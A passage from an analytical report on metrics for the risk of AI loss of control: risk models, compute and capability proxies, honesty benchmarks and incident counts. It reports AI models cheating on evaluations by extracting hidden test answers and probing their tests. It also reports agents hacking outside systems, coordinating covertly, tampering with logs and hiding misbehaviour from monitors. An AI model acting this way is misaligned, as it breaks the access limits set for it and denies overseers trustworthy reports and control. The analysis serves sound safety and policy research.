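Simple numbers show why. Suppose a risk model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if the tests are accurate, and the true chance is 1 in 10 if they aren't. If there is a 2% chance that the tests are misleading, the total is:

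- 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0021, or about 1 in 480

Misleading tests account for 95% of this total, so refining the rest of the model would hardly change the total. The sum is easy, and Murray and colleagues explain how to include shared causes in a model. The 2% is hard to estimate because the usual way to estimate something about an AI system is to test it.

### The dispute over terrorism

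Risk analysts argued about the same problem after the US Department of Homeland Security began applying PRA to terrorism. The usual formula multiplied together the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and its consequences. Barry Ezell and colleagues defended this approach, claiming that probabilities for terrorist attacks were not fundamentally different from those for natural or engineered systems.

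Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can respond to the assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. A terrorist who knows the ranking might choose the third, avoiding the top two because the authorities will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they are unlikely to work. The attacks the experts thought most likely then have no chance of happening. A less confident terrorist might pick whichever attack the experts think would succeed, so even a random ranking would come true.

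Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can also learn things that the defender doesn't know. In another of their examples, a terrorist can attempt either plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for each plan.

A conventional analysis assumes that the terrorist will choose B, since it is more likely to work, and advises the defender to concentrate on B. But suppose the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, and he will then try A, which nobody has defended. The best choice depends on what he can find out, as the expected deaths in their example show:

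| What the terrorist can find out first | Defend B only | Defend both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox advise the defender to consider all the probabilities that fit what he knows, rather than a single one for each attack, and to choose the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here that means defending against both plans, which limits expected deaths to 144,000 in all three cases.

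Ezell responded that his critics had merely "repackaged" limitations that he and his colleagues had already identified. In their reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, the critics complained that he had addressed none of their technical points. They also argued that asking intelligence analysts to imagine what terrorists know can be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't. Both sides accepted that PRA had limits but disagreed about whether it could still produce a usable probability.

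Terrorism is an imperfect precedent. Terrorists are known to want to attack, but it is uncertain whether an AI system would have harmful goals at all. Developers can also run the same AI system thousands of times under different conditions, which intelligence agencies can't do with a terrorist. But the examples apply to any attacker, human or not, that chooses what to do using information the defender lacks, as an AI system would if it were sandbagging.

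### Analysing control without a probability

Some safety engineers would give up the search for a probability. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes research arguing that classic methods based on component failures or probabilities can't be applied to loss of control. One proposed replacement is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

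STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst draws a diagram showing what each controller controls and what information it receives, then asks how each action could be unsafe. A controller might not act when needed, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time or stop too soon.

In a PRA, an analyst would estimate how often operators shut down pumps that the reactor needs, as they did at Three Mile Island. In STPA, she would ask why shutting down the pumps seemed right to the operators, and trace the mistake to the misleading valve indicator. She could then recommend an instrument that shows the valve's real position, even if she didn't know how often operators make mistakes.

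*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies this way of thinking to AI systems that companies use internally. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to a company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. Suppose a company takes two days to notice and reverse a bad change, but such a change could do serious damage within one day. By this definition, the company has already lost control, even if its AI never makes a bad change.

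This approach also suits the passive route better than PRA does. An analyst can ask whether the people who approve an AI system's decisions still have the time and knowledge to refuse, and she doesn't have to identify the day they lost control.

STPA produces a list of weaknesses, though, which is a poor substitute for a summary risk metric. A company could report how many weaknesses it has yet to fix, but a more careful analysis would find more of them, so a low count might mean either that the system is safe or that the analysis was careless.

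### The value of rough models

Supporters of quantified models reply that making even a bad estimate forces people to state their assumptions. Murray and colleagues publish their numbers partly so that experts can see where they disagree. Suppose one analyst expects the system with ten attempts to fail 0.01 times a year, and another expects it to fail once a year. If both use the same model, they may find that they agree about the safeguards and the number of attempts, and disagree only about whether one attempt in ten would be well timed. They then know what to investigate, which they would not learn from averaging their answers.

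This is a good reason to build the models, and the terrorism example supports it. The defender could see that protecting both targets was safer without settling on a probability. But that conclusion came from the model's structure, and a regulator who wanted a summary risk metric would need the model's final figure.

If an AI system behaves strategically, the model also cannot reliably show which weakness to fix first. In reactor safety, the usual defence of an uncertain CDF is that it can still do this. Suppose a system makes ten attempts a year, nine through one weakness and one through another, and each has a 1% chance of success. The model gives 0.1 failures a year and implies that closing the first weakness would cut this to 0.01. But if the system then makes all ten attempts through the second weakness, the figure stays at 0.1. Closing both would work, but the model's ranking would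 have made the second seem unimportant.

Analysts can at least be open about how little they know. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a ladder of methods that starts with identifying the worst case. Near the top, analysts draw a family of risk curves, which show the probability of each level of harm and the analysts' confidence in that probability. An honest analysis of loss of control would probably produce curves so far apart that a limit set anywhere between them would be met on some curves and exceeded on others.

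A developer could also bring its figure below a limit by describing the same danger in more steps. If a path to disaster has five steps and experts give each an 80% chance, the overall probability is 33%. If the developer splits each step in two and the experts again give each an 80% chance, the overall probability falls to 11%. The experts ought to give higher probabilities for smaller steps, and Murray and colleagues have rules to prevent double counting, but without a record of past losses of control, no one could check which figure was closer to the truth.

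## Capability and computing power as proxies

Surveys and risk models both rest on expert judgement, but developers can already measure how much computation went into training an AI system and how hard a task it can do. A regime could use either measure as a proxy for the risk of losing control.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about:

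- 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This model would fall just short of that threshold, while one with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would exceed it. The developer of a model above the threshold has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the serious risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer can still argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold that does.

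Compute has advantages as a legal trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, an inspector can check it from the number of chips and how long they ran, and the model can't influence it. It also adds up across companies, as tonnes of CO2 do, so an authority could in principle set a total and divide it among them. But the risk doesn't add up like this. Training ten models with 10²⁴ operations each takes as much compute as training one with 10²⁵, but there is no reason to think the ten together carry the same risk as the one.

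Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body for leading AI developers, explains why compute tracks risk only loosely. So far, models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold can miss small dangerous models and flag too many large harmless ones for evaluators to examine. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁵ model in five years with about 3 × 10²³ operations, far below the EU's threshold. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses while answering, which can improve its results considerably. The forum concludes that compute is at best an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

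### METR's time horizon

A closer look usually means testing what the model can do. The best-known summary of such tests is the time horizon devised by METR, a research non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses a suite of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts'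 estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model's horizon is two hours and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. The curve then predicts:

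| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The result measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often misread it as how long the model can work unsupervised. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The result is also an average over an uneven set of skills. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third and failed every time on another third. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier tasks.

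The 50% threshold is statistically convenient, and METR also reports the 80% horizon. For loss of control, low success rates may matter more, because a system that makes many attempts to evade its operators might need only one to work. The model in the example would have a 1% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 200 hours, if the curve held that far out. That figure would be unreliable without many very long tasks to test it.

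The time horizon has been a very informative measure of progress in AI. According to *Measuring AI Ability*, it doubled about every seven months from 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year, and the growth may have sped up since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

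### The GPT-5.6 Sol result

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the most recent measurement and the least usable. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in its usual set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

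The time horizon depends on what METR does with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas JPMorgan's change of model only halved its unit's VaR. At one doubling every seven months, a factor of 24 amounts to more than two and a half years of progress. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

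Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The standard method could mislead a regulator who used it to assess loss of control. Suppose two models are equally skilled, but one often cheats and the other never does. The one that cheats gets the shorter horizon and so looks safer, although most people would rather supervise the honest one. METR's rule makes sense for measuring honest skill, but cheating runs are still evidence about the model's conduct.

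METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These grounds are reasonable, but weighing them takes the sort of expert judgement that a summary risk metric is meant to reduce the need for.

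OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, since METR had seen confidential material. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies for managing severe risks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, capability thresholds are the most common thresholds in such policies, though risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly, would be better in principle. Aviation regulators can set a risk threshold for catastrophic failures per flight hour because they have accident data and understand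 how aircraft fail. AI developers lack both the data and the understanding, so the forum presents capability thresholds as a compromise.

Most capability thresholds are verbal descriptions of what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared the main developers' frameworks in November 2025. Google DeepMind's had one level for models that speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate and another for models that can do all the work of an AI research team. It also had two exploratory levels for the reasoning a model would need to undermine human control. The first required automated monitoring, and the company was still working out what to require at the second. OpenAI's framework had a "High" and a "Critical" level for each risk it tracked, but no clear rule for deciding from test results whether a model had reached either.

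A verbal threshold can still be useful. A panel could probably agree that a model which does all of a research team's work has crossed it. Agreement would be harder for a model that does almost all of the work, which is where a developer has most to gain from deciding that its model hasn't crossed the threshold.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI did set a numerical limit for loss of control. In August 2025, it required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark, before release. The limit was still in place when the Future of Life Institute made its comparison.

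*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to separate honesty from accuracy. A wrong answer is a lie if the model knows the right one and an inaccuracy if it doesn't. Testers therefore ask the same thing twice, once neutrally to find out what the model believes and once in a situation that pushes it to lie. For instance, they might tell it to promote a drug and then ask about a side effect it knows of. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark, including requests to make up statistics and to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

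The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Dodging the question doesn't count as a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a set of 1,000 questions, so on a set of that size the limit would have allowed up to 499 lies.

xAI exceeded the limit within a week. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a model built for programming. xAI released it anyway, on the grounds that few people would use it as a general assistant. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the limit made no exception for programming models. It is also odd to exempt them from a limit meant for loss of control, since a programming agent can run commands and change files. xAI thought its own safety training might be partly responsible for the high rate, because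 it had taught the model to answer every request that wasn't clearly malicious.

Later results look much better, but they come from different versions of the test:

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | MASK, modified |
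| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK, regraded |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK, regraded |

Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives two rates for Grok 4 Fast, one above the limit and one below it, so whether the model complied depended on a setting. The figure for Grok 4.20 comes from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). For the last two models, xAI stopped counting a false statement as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. The change is sensible, but the table doesn't show how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% is due to greater honesty and how much to the new grading.

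xAI (2025) kept the limit in the December 2025 version of the framework, but xAI (2026) dropped it from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 and put no other number in its place. The company now promises to estimate the probability and severity of each risk and to release a model only if it finds them acceptable. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* calls the MASK result a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". According to xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, the rate nearly tripled from the previous model, Grok 4.5, though both rates are so low that the increase would not have breached the old limit.

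MASK measures what a model tends to do under pressure, not what it is able to do, so the limit was not strictly a capability threshold. That should have made it more relevant to loss of control, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues harmful goals of its own. That is a little too strong, since people can hardly supervise a system whose reports they can't believe. But the model in MASK lies because its instructions or the situation push it to. A model that lies to its operators for its own reasons is a greater worry, and it could score 0%. The Future of Life Institute found no threat scenario behind the number 1 in 2, and no safeguard that depended on it. The NRC's benchmark for core damage, by contrast, is a proxy for a stated goal about deaths near the plant.

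### Ability and likelihood

Capability is a necessary condition for a system to escape human control, but not the only one. Suppose a model is able to disable its monitoring software, it tries to in 1 of every 1,000 long tasks, and other safeguards stop 90% of the attempts. It then succeeds in 1 long task in 10,000. If the developer improves the safeguards so that they stop 99% of the attempts, the rate falls to 1 in 100,000, although the model's time horizon and training compute are unchanged.

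Regulating AI by capability is therefore similar to regulating reactors by their power output. Output is easy to measure and is a reasonable guide to which plants need the most attention. But installing a second emergency generator lowers a plant's core damage frequency without changing its output.

For the same reason, these proxies can't show whether safety is improving. New models are usually more capable than old ones, so a regulator who followed the time horizon would report growing danger every year, even if safeguards were improving faster than the models. A developer could lower its number only by releasing a weaker model. People who want AI development to slow down might welcome that, but a regime meant to reward better safeguards as well would need a second measure for them. In its comparison, the Future of Life Institute looked for both a "key risk indicator" for the danger and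 a "key control indicator" for the safeguards, and found that developers had mostly described them in words rather than numbers.

How much the missing factors matter depends on how capable models are. METR concentrated on capability in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol because it thinks capability is the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, but it expects models' goals and conduct to matter more as models improve. A model's intentions and safeguards hardly matter until it is capable of causing harm, after which they account for most of the difference between a safe system and a dangerous one, and a capability score doesn't measure them.

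### Saturation and test awareness

A test stops being informative when models can do nearly all of it. The time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, so METR needs tasks that the model often fails. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Longer tasks take a lot of skilled work to make, since timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours. METR also says it can't test every model, and in May it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those it had no figure for.

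The same thing happened to xAI's measure at the other end of the scale. Once the dishonesty rate is below 2%, further changes depend on a handful of questions and how the grader reads them.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. xAI admitted in its December 2025 framework that this could happen, whether or not the model intends it. In 9% of cases in xAI's own audit of Grok 4.20, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and xAI noted that the model could have recognised the test in other cases without mentioning it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about how its tests worked.

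This makes good results harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide it. A bank supervisor who sees fewer exceptions doesn't have this problem, because losses can't learn to avoid detection. Compute is the only proxy here that avoids it, since the model's behaviour doesn't affect the count.

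### Proxies as triggers

The Frontier Model Forum argues that setting thresholds in advance keeps a company from having to improvise safety decisions and gives it time to prepare safeguards that take long to build. For these purposes, a proxy only has to indicate that a model might be dangerous, not measure how much risk it poses. A false alarm leads to some extra testing, so a regime can set the threshold low and accept that many models above it will be harmless.

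Imprecise numbers are often good enough for that. Suppose a regime required extra monitoring for any model with a time horizon above 10 hours. All three of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are above that threshold, so the regulator could act without deciding how to treat cheating, although the interval around the lowest estimate extends down to 5 hours. A reading of "more than 16 hours" would also be enough. If the threshold were 50 hours, the decision would depend entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

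Low readings can also be useful. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk step up from earlier models, partly because its time horizon was in line with the trend. One of the dangers METR considered was "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself and operates beyond human control. If a model can't yet do the tasks this requires, a regulator has a good reason to leave it alone for now, provided the model didn't hold back in the tests.

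But a trigger has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose, purely for illustration, that models became dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours and proper safeguards took a year to build. The trigger would have to be set at about 30 hours, because the horizon grows more than threefold in a year even at the older, slower rate. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure 30 hours. Nobody knows what time horizon, or how much training compute, a system would actually need to escape human control, whereas a town can survey a road and calculate the river height that would flood it. Developers and regulators therefore have to choose the trigger by judgement, and can defend it only as a cautious guess.

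Crossing the threshold also has to have consequences. In August 2025, xAI's test gave a result of 71.9%, above the limit of 50%, but the company still released the model.

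## Incident counts and rates of misbehaviour

A regulator could also count what AI systems have done rather than assess what they are able to do. Someone could record each time an agent deletes files its user told it to keep or enters a computer unrelated to its task, much as the NRC records near misses at reactors. This is the only one of the four candidate measures that starts from real events, and there have been many in 2026.

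### The records

The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, had reached entry 1,697 by September 2026. That entry concerns a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. This may be a harm involving AI, but no system escaped human control. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry in a similar monitor, although it covers a news story about more than 300 separate incidents. Totals from such databases depend heavily on what journalists choose to write about.

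The nearest thing to a time series comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs with funding from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a chat. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 they collected about 3.4 million posts. One language model filtered out 94.6%. A second, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence of "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the user or developer, or of related behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction. After excluding experiments and merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

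The Observatory has continued the count. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the Observatory's monthly figures for the summer and a total of 1,664 incidents for the year so far. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* gives the rate up to early August.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
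| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | About 340 | 11.3 |

Incidents nearly doubled between June and July, as the press reported, but June was a low month. The August rate of 11.3 a day was more than five times the October rate but only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5, in March. These comparisons assume that the Observatory has kept its method the same.

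The total is also sensitive to the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182 and a cut-off of 7 only 30. When two human experts scored a sample of 52 posts, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their joint score was 0.77. These figures are respectable for a judgement of this kind, but if the Observatory switched to a slightly stricter model, the count could fall sharply even if AI systems behaved as before.

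Most of the incidents caused minor or reversible harm. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user kept telling it to stop. In the only incident to score 8, an agent published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer of a widely used software library after he rejected its code. Some of the more damaging cases, such as a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, may have happened because an agent misjudged the consequences of its actions, not because it had a hidden aim.

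### The summer's incidents as measurements

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Three outside investigators, including Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports that about 1,200 agents, running in separate environments, used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on the test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

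This event can yield very different numbers. The 700 agents that took part in the attack were 58% of those on the message board, but about 2% of all agents if OpenAI ran 30,000. An incident database would record one event. The 700 agents are not 700 separate pieces of evidence, because they were coordinating with one another. The 58% figure is some evidence of how readily agents join an attack that others have organised. To estimate how often a test leads to such an attack, an analyst would need to know how many similar tests OpenAI had run without one.

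Anthropic's disclosures also leave out the number of evaluations run. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport quotes the company's statement that its system had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. By September the company had disclosed four incidents, all from evaluations that it had connected to the internet by mistake. In one, a model looking for a fictional target reached a real business with a similar name. Four incidents would be alarming in 100 evaluations but much less so in 100,000.

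AISI did publish a denominator for its July tests, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15%. But Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against treating this as a failure rate for commercial products. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking requests. It found no resulting real-world harm. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* adds that AISI stopped the runs after noticing unusual data transfers, and isolated the machines within an hour.

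Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A single run can produce several actions, and the two models may not have had the same number of runs, so Mythos 5 is not necessarily more than eight times as likely to misbehave.

The later AISI test allows a cleaner comparison. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The attacks were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again switched off. The newer model misbehaved more than four times as often as the older one, a result a regulator could use if the conditions were otherwise the same.

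The 29.2% doesn't show how often Astra would do this for customers, because testers design such situations to bring out bad behaviour. If 1 real task in 10,000 offered a similar temptation, and the model responded as it did in the test, there would be one attack in about 34,000 tasks. If only 1 task in 10 million offered it, there would be one attack in about 34 million. The test measures very well how often the model gives in to the temptation, but the rate of attacks depends just as much on how often real tasks offer it, which nobody has measured.

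### More incidents from safer systems

An incident count can rise while each system becomes safer. Suppose that a company's agents do four times as much work in their second year:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 4 million |
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Incidents have doubled while the rate per task has halved. The rate better shows whether the agents are becoming more reliable. But if every incident has the same small chance of turning into a disaster, the total risk has doubled. In the same way, a growing fleet of reactors can have more accidents even as each plant becomes safer. Regulators would therefore want both figures.

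A public count also depends on how many incidents people report. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing incidents with the posts that passed their first screening, which show how much people were discussing the subject. Between the first and last months of their data, monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 and these posts by a factor of 1.7, so incidents relative to posts rose by a factor of about 2.9. If the rate per task stayed the same, the use of AI agents must have nearly tripled between the autumn and the end of the winter. That is plausible, since developers released several new coding agents in those months, as well as OpenClaw, a popular free framework for running agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that greater use, better reporting and worse behaviour could each explain part of the rise. To estimate how prone models are to scheming, they would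 also need to know how often a model could have schemed but didn't, which posts on X can't show.

Company disclosures are even harder to turn into a trend. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI promised to report unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, even when they harmed nobody. AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) describes the first six cases, none of which had serious consequences. In November the company disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email. A company that starts publishing events as minor as this will appear to have more incidents than before, and more than a rival that publishes nothing.

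Differences in reporting have affected counts of nuclear events for decades. In their database of events at power plants, Wheatley and colleagues found that North America had 55% of the events relevant to core damage but only 29% of the world's reactor-years. Northern and western Europe had 23% of the events and 37% of the reactor-years. By these figures, North American plants had three times as many events per reactor-year as those in northern and western Europe. Wheatley and colleagues don't appear to take this difference at face value. They note that regulators in some countries, including the United States, publish much more than others, and that the database is less complete for minor events.

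Disclosures also arrive late. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, 12 weeks later. In another case, agents tried to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June, and Transluce, an outside research group, reported it on 28 September. The latest months in any such record will therefore show fewer incidents than occurred. Some events also appear more than once. AISI described Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code in August, and Anthropic published its own review of the same episode in October.

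### From an incident to a probability

Reactor precursors are useful because a model converts each event into a probability of core damage. There is no agreed model for converting AI incidents into a probability of loss of control, so even a perfect count of incidents would lack this step.

For the Hugging Face attack, an analyst would have to identify the barriers between the event and a loss of control that people could not easily reverse. One barrier was detection. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Others might be the agents' dependence on OpenAI's computers and people's ability to shut those down. But there is no accepted list of these barriers, or record of how often they fail.

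Without such a measure, experts describe the incidents in words or rank them by severity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by the Hindustan Times, calls the attack a "significant" loss of control because the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, puts the summer's incidents at Level 2 on a warning scale from 0 to 5. The scale helps officials decide how much attention to give an incident, but it doesn't measure how likely a Level 2 event is to become a Level 5.

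Without that chance, the same count is compatible with very different levels of risk. Suppose there are 300 incidents a month, or 3,600 a year. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a serious loss of control, we should expect one about every 280 years. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, we should expect three or four every year. A year without one would be some evidence against the higher figure, under which it would have less than a 3% chance of happening. But it would do little to distinguish 1 in 20,000 from one in a million, a 50-fold difference in risk, because a year without one is likely under both.

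The Observatory recorded 516 incidents at a score of 5, 152 at 6, 29 at 7, 1 at 8 and none at 9. Astronomers estimate large asteroid impacts from small ones, but this pattern can't support a similar prediction about disasters. The score combines the seriousness of the behaviour with the strength of the evidence, so an incident can score higher because somebody posted a clearer screenshot.

### Whether small failures predict large ones

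Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their count to near-miss reporting in aviation. They argue that today's incidents do limited harm mainly because agents work mostly with code and data, which people can often restore from backups. An agent that bypasses a block on deleting files might also bypass safeguards in a power grid if given access to one. Stix and colleagues argue that an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control, without any misaligned goal, if a highly capable system had enough access and permissions. Minor incidents and loss of control could then share a cause, and a count of wiped databases would show how often people give agents more power than the agents can safely use.

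Events over the summer partly support this. Before the Hugging Face attack, the Observatory had found many cases of agents getting round restrictions to finish a task. Newport reports that an OpenAI employee later acknowledged earlier worrying incidents at the company. Transluce thinks the attempts on the Canadian website were consistent with the activity of OpenAI's agents, though it couldn't confidently link the two. In June, someone with a complete record of incidents would have had good reason to worry.

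The public count, however, fell from a peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March to about half that in June, the month before the attack. This is not very surprising, since the Observatory tracks products in public use and the attack came from a test inside a company. But a regime that used the count as its trigger would have been relaxing its restrictions just before the attack.

The opposing view is that a very capable system's worst failure would follow few smaller incidents. Such a system might wait for a safeguard to fail. It might also conceal its misbehaviour, which would lower the count because the Observatory can record only what users notice and post. Suppose that AI systems act covertly against their users 1,000 times a month, and users notice and post 30% of the cases, so the count is 300. If a new generation does it 2,000 times a month but users notice and post only 5%, the count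 falls to 100. A regulator relying on the count would report a two-thirds drop even though the behaviour had doubled.

There is already a little evidence of unreliable records. Greenblatt writes that the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were not genuine. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of a model giving a false account of its own reasoning, but suggest that users might not notice one.

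A catastrophe can also occur without smaller incidents beforehand even when no strategic behaviour is involved. Before 2011, precursor data from Japanese reactors gave little sign of what a tsunami could do to an entire site.

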